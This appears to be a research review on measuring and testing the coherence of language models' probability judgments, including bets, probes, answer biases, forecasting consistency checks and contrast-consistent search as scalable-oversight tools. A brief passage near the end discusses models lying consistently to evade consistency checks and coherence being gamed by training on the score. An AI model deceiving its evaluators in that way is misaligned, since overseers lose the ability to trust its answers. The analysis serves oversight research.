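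Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 runs. When they asked it to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 0.7 and 0.3. Training models to follow instructions makes their sampling less accurate. For OLMo-2, an open model with published training stages, the distance between the requested and actual distributions rose from 0.236 before this training to 0.442 after its last stage, on a scale from 0 to 1.

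This distortion turns leanings into certainties, which can hide, exaggerate or create incoherence. Credences of 0.7 in P and 0.6 in not-P are incoherent, but a model that always gave the likelier answer would say yes to both and look much more incoherent than it is. Credences of 0.6 in P, 0.6 in Q and 0.3 in "P and Q" are coherent, but always giving the likelier answer turns them into 1, 1 and 0, which are incoherent. Sampled credences also pass one coherence test automatically, because the frequencies of the different answers to a single question always add up to 1.

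### Bets and decisions

Suppose a bet gains r points if a statement is true and loses 1 point if it is false. Someone with credence c expects to gain cr − (1 − c), which is positive when c is greater than 1/(r + 1). So a model that accepts the bet at r = 4 but refuses it at r = 2 behaves as if its credence is between 0.2 and 0.33.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, compared such bets with two equivalent instructions. One told the model to act if the probability exceeded a given threshold, and the other gave the penalties for acting wrongly and for failing to act. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to act on a bet than to act on either instruction. This could be risk aversion, in which case credences inferred from bets would be too low. The effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

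Smolin and Wilder also tested whether one number could explain a model's answers to 16 prompts about the same event, including probability questions, decisions and bets. They used 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they inferred a hidden degree of belief z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The log odds of choosing an action were a linear function of the log odds of z.

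For the most capable models, z ranked the cases correctly in 80% to 95% of pairs. A single stated probability achieved over 90% of this predictive performance in the best models, which is a good reason to ask them for one. A constant answer could not do well on this test because it gives no ranking to predict. But a model that picked a random side in each case and stuck to it would do very well. The test also covers only one event at a time, so a model could pass it for P and for not-P while its two values of z added up to 1.4.

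A model's decisions can also reveal information that its stated probability leaves out. If that probability summarises everything the model knows about a patient's diagnosis, then once we know it, we should learn nothing more about the true diagnosis from the model's decision. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that decisions did carry extra information in medical tasks, though not much in the strongest models. This test only works where the true answers are known. Yamin and colleagues point out that random decisions paired with random probabilities would also pass it, so they also require a model's decisions to change systematically with its stated probabilities.

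### Probes on internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and estimates how likely a statement is to be true, so the model doesn't need to answer a question.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* applied probes to 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe gave probabilities for three labels: true, false and neither. The third label covered statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. The researchers probed pairs of statements, x and P, along with the conditional "Given x, P". They counted the conditional as neither true nor false when x was false, so it can't be more likely to be true than P is.

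Almost no pairs met all such conditions exactly, but the median correction needed across models was only 1.5 percentage points per probability for the locations of cities, 5.2 for the uses of medicines and 6.2 for the meanings of words. Each correction is the root mean square of the changes to the nine probabilities for a pair and its conditional.

Such small corrections may be less impressive than they look, since a probe that gave one third to each label for every statement would need none. The researchers ruled out this trivial answer by training the probe on statements with known labels. But as Yamin and colleagues note, the labels bring in information from outside the model, so we can't simply treat the probe's output as the model's belief. The choice of probe also matters, since a simpler one produced larger departures from coherence on the same models.

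Probes seem to avoid some of the distortion that comes from answering questions. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that negating statements did not affect how well probes separated true statements from false ones, but made the probability of the answer "true" a worse guide to which were true. Its main finding, however, was that the probes relied on superficial resemblance to familiar text.

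### The tendency to say yes or no

People in surveys tend to agree with statements whatever their content, which researchers call acquiescence bias. A model with a strong form of this bias agrees with every statement, but a model with a weaker form can still have real knowledge. In that case, it is better to treat the bias as measurement error and try to remove it.

Suppose a model's credence in P is c, but the yes-or-no format adds a fixed amount d to the probability of "yes". When we ask about P and then about not-P, we get

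a = c + d

b = (1 − c) + d.

Suppose a model has credence c in a claim, and a bias towards yes adds d to its answers about both the claim and its negation. If those answers are a and b, their sum exceeds 1 by 2d, and subtracting the bias from a gives the original credence, (1 + a − b)/2. For example, answers of 0.9 and 0.5 imply a credence of 0.7 and a bias of 0.2. This is also the nearest coherent credence under squared error, so the repair that the accuracy argument favours is the right correction for this kind of bias. If the model agrees equally with every claim, however, the formula always gives 0.5 and recovers nothing about the original credences. It also fails when the bias would push an answer above 1. With the same bias of 0.2, a credence of 0.9 produces answers of 1 and 0.3, which the formula corrects to 0.85.

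Asking only one version of a question can suggest the wrong direction of bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models 3,394 English questions about legal texts in several forms. Braun concluded that models lean towards "no", because they usually answered "no" more often than they chose the second option in a neutral version of the question. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means choosing the first option, so this is the wrong comparison for that form. A consistent respondent would say "yes" to exactly one question in each pair of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" Braun's counts give the following totals.

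| Model | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | Yes answers per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 1.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 1.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 1.30 |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 0.98 |

On this comparison, four of the five models answer yes too often and GPT-4o is nearly balanced. GPT-4o's answers could still be contradictory on many questions, because double yeses and double noes would cancel out in the total.

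Other models lean towards no. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found more negative answers to yes-or-no questions than to multiple-choice questions that tested the same knowledge. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found a strong bias towards yes in some models and towards no in others. It measures a model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer is yes and questions whose correct answer is no, and uses the lower figure as the score. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores 0, instead of the 50% it would get if the two accuracies were averaged.

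Newer models still have these biases. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on moral dilemmas. The paper measured bias by the same excess, a + b − 1, which runs from −1 for always saying no to 1 for always saying yes. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91. Most of this bias was towards the word "no", and the rest was towards whichever option came last. Turning reasoning on moved the score 0.70 closer to zero.

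Pairing opposite questions doesn't catch every bias. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only −0.08 on yes-or-no questions without reasoning. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the labels A and B, and varied their order and meaning, the model favoured the affirmative option by 0.42. A tester can avoid this by letting the model state its decision in its own words and having a second model classify it. Two families of classifying models agreed on 99.3% of these answers. This method yields a decision rather than a credence, so a tester who needs a number would still have to ask for one, or repeat the question and count the answers.

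### The position of the answer

Multiple-choice questions avoid the words "yes" and "no", but models may favour an option because of its place in the list. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer to each of four positions in turn. With five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 56.9 percentage points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Position affected larger models much less in English. When prompted to think step by step, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English but by 20.8 in Chinese. Models trained to reason at length before answering showed almost no position bias.

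A model that always chooses B is coherent on any one question, since it gives one option a credence of 1 and the others 0. The contradiction appears only when the tester reorders the options and compares the credences that the same option gets in different positions. Averaging over all the positions gives every option the same credence, which is also coherent but doesn't suggest that the model knows the answer.

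### The same question in two formats

We can extend this comparison to any two formats of the same question. If a model has credence 0.8 in a statement in one format and 0.5 in another, an opponent can sell it a $1 ticket on the statement for $0.80 and buy one back for $0.50. The payouts cancel, so the opponent makes $0.30 on two tickets, or 0.15 per unit staked. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tests the same requirement under the name extensionality, which means that an event's probability should not depend on how the event is described.

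Dragonevskiy used such bets in the study of four small models whose pooled median incoherence was below the planned cut-off. The study used three formats: yes-or-no questions in Russian, true-or-false questions in English and numbered choices in Russian. Dragonevskiy read credences from the first token of each answer. The last two columns compare the first two formats, the only ones that worked properly.

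| Model | Median incoherence within a format | Average profit across two formats | Statements with a profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.064 | 13.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

An average profit of 0.151 means the credences in the same statement differed by about 0.30 between formats. The gap doesn't shrink steadily with model size, since the 7-billion-parameter model did worse than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two formats also used different languages, so some of the gap may come from weaker Russian or English rather than the form of the question.

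The bets also exposed three faults in the readout itself:

- A Cyrillic letter that labelled an option matched the first token of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the meaning of some answers, and Dragonevskiy discarded the first run.
- A template for a model's reasoning mode used up the first token of the answer, so the readout missed the answer.
- Answers to the numbered choices barely agreed with the other formats, with correlations between about 0.02 and 0.4, and they flipped when an irrelevant introduction came first.

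Dragonevskiy had planned to exclude questions where less than half the probability fell on valid answers, but this filter caught none of the three faults. In the first case, plenty of probability fell on valid tokens that meant the wrong thing.

Bets across formats are no protection against trivial answers, because a constant answer gives the same credence in every format.

### Why imitation leads to different credences in different contexts

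Dragonevskiy also offers a theorem to explain how a perfectly trained model could have this fault. Suppose half of a model's training texts come from a newspaper that always says the new bridge will open this year, and half from a blog that always says it won't. Each is consistent, but they contradict each other. Formal language appears in 80% of the newspaper's texts and 20% of the blog's.

1. Among the formal texts, the newspaper's share is 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. Among the informal texts, it is 0.2.

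2. Ordinary training penalises the model by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the model does best by matching the real frequencies.

3. The best possible model therefore gives the bridge's opening a credence of 0.8 after formal text and 0.2 after informal text.

4. An opponent who sells it a $1 ticket in the formal context and buys one back in the informal context makes $0.60 whether or not the bridge opens.

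In general, if the authors' rates of formal language are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, the model's two credences equal those rates. The profit is ρ on the two tickets, or ρ/2 per unit staked. More data or a larger model doesn't help, because either one only brings the credences closer to these frequencies. The model is coherent within each context, since an average of coherent credences is coherent. The fault arises because the training penalty never compares credences in the same statement across contexts.

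One objection is that the model is right to change its credence when the wording becomes more or less formal. In the training texts, formal language is evidence about who is writing, and the laws of probability require conditioning on evidence. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that the evidence loses its meaning once people use the model to answer questions, because a person's choice between formal and informal language doesn't affect whether the bridge will open. The model's credences are rational as predictions of text but not as answers about the bridge.

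This reply works only if the wording carries no evidence about the statement, so a tester has to choose the formats carefully. Irrelevant details are a clearer case, and Andrews and Sarkar found that they can increase incoherence tenfold. The theorem also doesn't establish why the four small models disagreed across formats. All four had been further trained to follow instructions, so they were not pure imitators, and Dragonevskiy noticed the pattern only after the planned analysis.

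### The model, the conversation or the persona

Matta and colleagues argue that all of a model's reports must fit a single probability space, because every question is about the same world. If the reports don't fit, either the beliefs are incoherent or the readout misrepresents them. They suggest checking the readout by rewording the questions. If its results stay the same but are still incoherent, the beliefs themselves are incoherent.

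Matta and colleagues' sampling method fails this check, because rewording changed its credences by 0.163 on average. It also gave a two-step question higher confidence than the question's easier second step 31% of the time. Matta and colleagues attribute this to the model, but by their own reasoning the readout could be part of the cause.

The argument also assumes that all the reports describe the credences of a single entity. That entity could be the model's trained weights, one conversation in which those weights respond to a particular text, or a persona that the model adopts. Smolin and Wilder tested how much the conversation matters by having Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five separate times, then asking for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

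Taking a model's credence in P from one conversation and its credence in not-P from another can make coherent conversations look incoherent. Suppose one conversation leads to credences of 0.8 in P and 0.2 in not-P, and another leads to 0.6 and 0.4. A tester who takes P from the first and not-P from the second gets a total of 1.2. Averaging each credence over many such conversations gives 0.7 and 0.3, which are coherent and describe the model more than they describe any one conversation. Asking both questions in the same conversation also avoids the problem, but the model can then get its second answer by subtracting the first from 1.

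Smolin and Wilder's design suggests a better way to score one conversation. The tester can let the model reason once, copy the conversation, and ask about P in one copy and not-P in the other. Both answers are then based on the same reasoning, but the model can't adjust either one to fit the other.

The tester also has to keep persona instructions fixed. A model that plays a flat-earther in one conversation and an astronomer in another should give different answers about the shape of the Earth, just as the newspaper and the blog do about the bridge. An opponent could profit by betting with both personas even if each is coherent on its own. This matters if an accident of wording changed the persona, because users would then get different answers without asking for a different character.

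## Consistency tests of models whose answers cannot yet be checked

A tester with a sound way of measuring a model's credences can check them for coherence and find mistakes that grading cannot. People can still grade most of what AI models produce, because they know the answer or can work it out. But if a model surpasses its evaluators, or forecasts events that are years away, they may be unable to tell a wrong answer from a right one. They can still use simple logic to notice when two answers contradict each other, which means at least one is wrong. Researchers call the wider problem of supervising such models scalable oversight.

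Consistency tests would be much more useful if models with fewer contradictions were also right more often. Researchers can test this only on questions that people can already grade, so anyone who applies the result to harder questions has to assume that the relationship still holds.

### Contradictions in a superhuman chess engine

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues proposed consistency tests for models whose answers cannot yet be verified. Their clearest case was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and nobody can say what the right rating is. But the rules of chess imply that some positions should have the same rating. For example, if a position has no pawns and no castling rights, rotating the board should not change its rating.

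The engine's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of 200,000 positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one position from a master-level game, the engine gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but 0% after Black played the move the engine recommended. Searching eight times as much reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

An engine that rated every position as a draw would pass all of these chess checks, but it would lose its games, which would show that it was bad. Long-range forecasts have no equivalent of losing a game, so testers need some other reason to think that coherence is correlated with accuracy.

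### Building questions with known logical relations

Paleka and colleagues looked for such a reason by testing forecasters on events that happened after the models' training data ended, but whose outcomes the researchers could look up. They used two sets of questions:

- The first had 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where people forecast events. All of them resolved between May and August 2024.
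- The second had 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from news articles. News mostly reports things that happened, so most of these questions would have had the answer "yes". To balance them, a model swapped in other people, places or organisations.

GPT-4o then turned these base questions into groups for the ten consistency checks. It wrote a question about not-P to go with one about P, and a question about both events happening to go with a pair of questions. Random pairs can produce strange questions, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. So for each check that combined questions, a model rated 2,000 combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the best 200. Finally, another model rejected groups in which the intended logical relation didn't hold.

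A mistake in a test's logic makes good forecasts look incoherent. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which tests models on live prediction markets, gives the example of asking which people President Trump will officially meet in 2025. Several answers can be true, so their probabilities can properly add up to more than 1. A tester who treated the answers as mutually exclusive would penalise an accurate forecaster.

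The 15 forecasters were versions of GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, most tested both with and without written reasoning. Each forecaster answered every question in a separate query. Most answered 500 groups of questions per check, but o1-preview answered only 50 because of its cost.

Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for answering 0.5 to every question. One of these was Llama-3.1-8B without written reasoning. They said that keeping such forecasters would have unfairly favored their hypothesis, presumably because very weak models tend to be both inaccurate and inconsistent.

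### Which checks go with accuracy

The table shows how closely each check's violations tracked the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. "Profit" is the logarithmic market profit, and "scaled" is the measure based on simulated outcomes. The last column shows whether always answering one half passes the check.

| Check | Websites, profit | Websites, scaled | News, profit | News, scaled | Constant half |
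|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 | Passes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 | Passes |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 | Passes |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.06 | Passes |
| And | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 | Passes |
| Or | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 | Passes |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | 0.77 | −0.11 | 0.06 | Passes |
| But | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.77 | Fails |
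| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 | Fails |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | Fails |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 | Fails |

The three checks that constant half fails have an average correlation of 0.70, and the seven it passes average 0.28. The two conditional checks are among the best predictors on both sets of questions. Negation is a fair predictor on the website questions, but on the news questions, forecasters that violated it more were slightly more accurate.

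Cautious forecasting may explain part of this pattern. Suppose a forecaster's evidence supports 0.2 for P and 0.5 for Q given P, so 0.1 for both being true, but the forecaster moves every answer halfway towards 0.5. It then reports 0.35 for P, 0.65 for not-P, 0.5 for Q given P and 0.3 for both being true. It still passes the negation check, because 0.35 and 0.65 add up to 1. But it fails the conditional check, because 0.35 × 0.5 is 0.175, not 0.3, and a trader can make a profit of 0.022 from the difference, more than twice the threshold for failure. Moving towards 0.5 also worsens the expected Brier score, so here the conditional check detects a loss of accuracy that the negation check misses.

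Nobody has tested this explanation, and the "and" check doesn't fit it, since always answering one half passes that check and the check's average correlation is 0.66. The data are also thin, with no more than 14 forecasters left after the exclusions. Even if they were all independent, a measured correlation of 0.60 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.86, and −0.36 with anything from −0.75 to 0.21. The correlation of 0.92 is more secure, with a range of about 0.76 to 0.97. The real uncertainty is greater because many forecasters used the same underlying model, and because the best of ten checks will look good partly by luck.

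Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. For comparison, they found that error rates on the college-level questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, had a correlation of 0.55 with the Brier score on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The ten checks together had a somewhat stronger correlation on both sets, so they seem to provide some information about forecasting beyond general ability.

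### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar avoided faulty question groups by using events whose relations hold by construction. They showed each model a stock's previous 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked about each event in a separate session, for 100 combinations of stock and date from August to December 2025.

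The 15 models included Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, still had a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 on 6 of the 100 stock-days. The earlier example of two neighbouring ranges and their combination, with a profit of 0.0111, came from one of these stock-days.

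The rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in profit, the measure of coherence, but only 32 differed clearly in Brier score, the measure of accuracy.

This correlation is partly arithmetic, because the profit and the Brier score come from the same 14 answers. When the guaranteed profit is t, some coherent answer has a total squared error at least t² lower in every possible world. For Mistral Small 3.2, this adds at least about 0.003 to the Brier score, and the scores of all 15 models span only 0.019.

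Memorisation could also contribute. Andrews and Sarkar note that some of the models' training data may include the period the models were asked to forecast. A model that had memorised the returns would be both coherent and accurate, but we would learn nothing from this about its forecasts of events that haven't happened.

A model's coherence also depended heavily on how the researchers asked, although they tested this only with GPT-OSS-120B:

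- Asking about all 14 events in one query reduced the profit almost to the level that rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped.
- Asking about pairs of events with little logical connection increased the profit.
- Stating how often past returns fell in each range helped, but instructions to count them made the profit much larger. A recent headline about the company also increased it.
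- Irrelevant remarks usually increased the profit. These included "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" and a comment that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning.
- Averaging five runs helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time.

Andrews and Sarkar haven't shown that the ranking of the 15 models would stay the same with other prompts. A tester comparing models should therefore give them all identical prompts and ask each question separately.

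The researchers also asked for forecasts of one-day returns two, five and ten years after the original date. The average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, each more than three times the average for next-day forecasts. Nobody can yet calculate a Brier score for these longer-range forecasts, so they are the kind for which researchers want a consistency test.

### Inferring a hidden cause

Potash tested a more demanding kind of coherence on newer models. In one problem, several sources report on whether a textile plant will close. One of them is a newspaper that may be careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from the available records. The correct probabilities are 0.258 that the newspaper is careful, 0.114 that the plant will close if the newspaper is careful, and 0.374 that it will close if the newspaper is careless. These imply a probability of closure of 0.258 × 0.114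 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A coherent model's direct answer about the closure should match the probability implied by its own three numbers, even if those numbers differ from the correct ones.

Each question went to the model in a separate call. Potash measured the gap between the direct and implied answers in log odds, where a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Using three wordings for some problems made it possible to distinguish noise caused by wording from persistent incoherence, the part of the gap that remains however the question is worded. The last column gives the average distance between the direct answer and the truth, also in log odds.

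| Model | Average gap | Persistent incoherence | Wording noise | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

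The average gap varied about 4.5-fold across the seven models. The rank correlation between gap and error was 0.85, though seven models are too few to establish much. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, but Gemini's incoherence was more persistent and its error was much larger. This suggests that persistent incoherence is more worrying. DeepSeek V4-Pro doesn't fit the pattern, since its persistent incoherence was almost as high as Gemini's but its error was among the lowest.

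The comparison within each model may be more useful in practice. When a model's two answers differed by more than 0.5, the average error of its direct answer was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when they differed by at most 0.1. But the gap doesn't show which answer to trust. For gaps above 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini, but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had too few large gaps for their results to be very informative.

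More reasoning didn't seem to make models more coherent. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900. When a model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more coherent.

Simple checks found little incoherence in this study. Every model's probabilities for the possible hidden causes typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. By contrast, o1-mini failed more than half of the negation checks in the study by Paleka and colleagues. The models in this study are newer and more capable, but they were also given self-contained problems, so the comparison doesn't show that they would pass the same checks on open-ended forecasts.

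### Making forecasts coherent without making them accurate

All these correlations compare models or answers as they are. They don't show what happens to accuracy when someone deliberately changes a model's coherence.

Training for accuracy can improve coherence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 forecasting questions. The reward depended on accuracy and the Brier score, not consistency, but the model's long-term predictions still became much more consistent. The researchers measured this with checks from Paleka and colleagues, who had released 3,000 groups of questions about events up to 2028.

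The reverse is less reliable, as Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found with GPT-5.1 in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They gave the model web search and asked it 1,587 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, all published after the model's training data ended. For each question, another model wrote related ones, including the negation, a set of exclusive alternatives where possible, and a chain of events that each imply the next, such as winning an election by at least 5% and winning it by at least 1%. GPT-5.1's forecasts for an event and its negation should add up to 1, but the sum was typically off by about 0.22.

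The researchers then tried several ways to improve the forecasts. The last column of the table covers negations and sets of alternatives, whose probabilities should add up to 1.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to reconcile its own forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
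| Train a second model to revise the forecasts, using GPT-5.1's reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| The same, with no penalty for inconsistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| The same, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |

GPT-5.1's reconciled forecasts were perfectly coherent on these checks but less accurate than its original, incoherent forecasts. The second model's accuracy depended mainly on whether it could read the reasoning behind each forecast. Removing the penalty for inconsistency made its forecasts much less consistent but had no clear effect on their accuracy.

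This doesn't contradict the accuracy-dominance theorem, because the theorem concerns the total error over a group of questions, while the Brier scores here cover only the original question in each group. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for both. If 40% was right for the first question, changing it to 45% makes that answer worse.

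Coherence was also a poor guide to which kind of question GPT-5.1 answered more accurately. Its answers to negation pairs were less coherent for questions from prediction markets, with an average squared error of 0.077, than for questions from datasets such as economic statistics, where the error was 0.016. But its Brier score was better on the market questions, at 0.145 compared with 0.158.

### What the correlations support

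The evidence supports using coherence to compare ordinary models that attempt the same questions, and using large contradictions to decide which answers need attention. It doesn't support treating every low incoherence score as a sign of accuracy, because trivial answers can score low without being accurate.

The next table gives the scores trivial answers would get in two of the studies. The first two score columns use the 14 stock events, and the last uses the average gap in the hidden-cause problems.

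| Answer | Guaranteed profit | Brier score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 0.002 to 0.199 | 0.197 to 0.216 | 0.08 to 0.37 |
| Uniform assent | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Uniform denial | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Constant half | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Even split | 0 | 0.214 | 0 |
| Single-world answer | 0 | 0 or 0.57 | 0 |

On the stock events, constant half is less coherent and less accurate than every model tested, so it fits the correlation well. The even split, which gives each of the four ranges a probability of one quarter, doesn't fit because it is more coherent than all 15 models but its Brier score is close to their worst. The single-world answer is also perfectly coherent, and usually much less accurate.

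Trivial answers do even better on the hidden-cause problems. Constant half is coherent when there are two possible causes but not when there are three, so its average gap is smaller than Claude Haiku 5.5's. Uniform assent and uniform denial have no gap, because Potash limits probabilities to the range 0.01 to 0.99 before comparing them. The separate check that the causes' probabilities add up to 1 would catch uniform assent and uniform denial, but not the even split or the single-world answer.

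No real model in these studies answers like this, which is probably why the correlations are so high. Developers train models to answer questions well, and the abilities models gain from this help with both accuracy and coherence. If a developer instead trains a model on the coherence score, or keeps whichever version scores best on it, coherence can improve without those abilities improving.

Deliberate deception would be another exception. Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might help detect lies, assuming that true answers are easier to keep consistent than false ones. This is plausible for a model that has trouble lying consistently. But the same improvements in reasoning that take a model beyond its evaluators would also make it better at keeping false answers consistent, so the assumption becomes weaker for the models that would be most harmful to misjudge.

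## Unsupervised truth-finding and its defences against trivial solutions

A model that gives consistent but false answers may still distinguish true statements from false ones internally. Unsupervised truth-finding tries to recover what a model takes to be true without labelled answers. Most methods search for the credences or labels that best fit together. Trivial answers are a bigger danger here than in a consistency test, because the search will find a trivial answer whenever that is the easiest way to score well. Designers therefore have to build in defences, each of which works only under certain assumptions about the questions or the model.

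### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, an influential early method, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They worried that a model trained to imitate people will repeat their mistakes, and that one trained to win approval may make mistakes its evaluators can't detect. They hoped to find the truth in the model's activations instead, because truth follows logical rules that few other features follow. The method has six steps.

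1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, which is two texts that differ only in the answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token.
3. Average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract this average from each of them. Do the same for the "No" texts.
4. Set up a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, adds a constant, and converts the total into a credence between 0 and 1 that the text is true.
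5. Adjust the weights and the constant to minimise a loss that depends only on these credences.
6. For each question, average the credence in the "Yes" text with 1 minus the credence in the "No" text. Answer yes if the result is above 0.5.

If a is the credence in the "Yes" text and b is the credence in the "No" text, the loss for one question is

(a + b − 1)² + min(a, b)².

The first term measures consistency, since exactly one of the two texts is true and their credences should add up to 1. Giving every text a credence of 0.5 satisfies this perfectly, so Burns and colleagues added a second term that rewards confidence. This term is small only when at least one of the two credences is close to 0.

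| Probe's answer | a | b | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uniform assent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Uniform denial | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Unsure but coherent | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Confident, right or wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both terms are necessary. Without the confidence term, a model could achieve zero loss by assigning 0.5 to every statement, and without the consistency term it could do so by assigning 0 to every statement. With both terms, no constant answer achieves zero loss, because a constant k has a loss of 5k² − 4k + 1, which has a minimum of 0.2 at k = 0.4.

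The best constant is 0.4 rather than 0.5, and uniform assent scores worse than uniform denial, because the confidence term rewards credences near 0 but not near 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, corrected this asymmetry by taking the minimum over a, b, 1 − a and 1 − b. Uniform assent and uniform denial then both have a loss of 1, and 0.4 and 0.6 tie as the best constants.

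The confidence term also penalises uncertainty, even when the evidence warrants it. A probe with coherent credences of 0.7 and 0.3 can reduce its loss from 0.09 to 0 by changing them to 1 and 0. The probe's output is therefore more useful as a yes-or-no answer than as a credence.

### What subtracting the averages prevents

A probe can also reach zero loss by using only the last word. If it gives credence 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No", it is perfectly consistent and confident, but it answers yes to every question. This solution would be easy to find, because the last word is the most obvious difference between the two groups of texts.

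Subtracting each group's average removes this solution. The activations in each group then average zero, so the probe's total, before it is converted to a credence, averages to the probe's added constant in both groups. The probe's answer is yes when its total is higher for the "Yes" text than for the "No" text. If the answer were yes for every training question, the average total would be higher for the "Yes" texts, but the two averages are equal. So no linear probe can answer yes to every training question, or no to every one.

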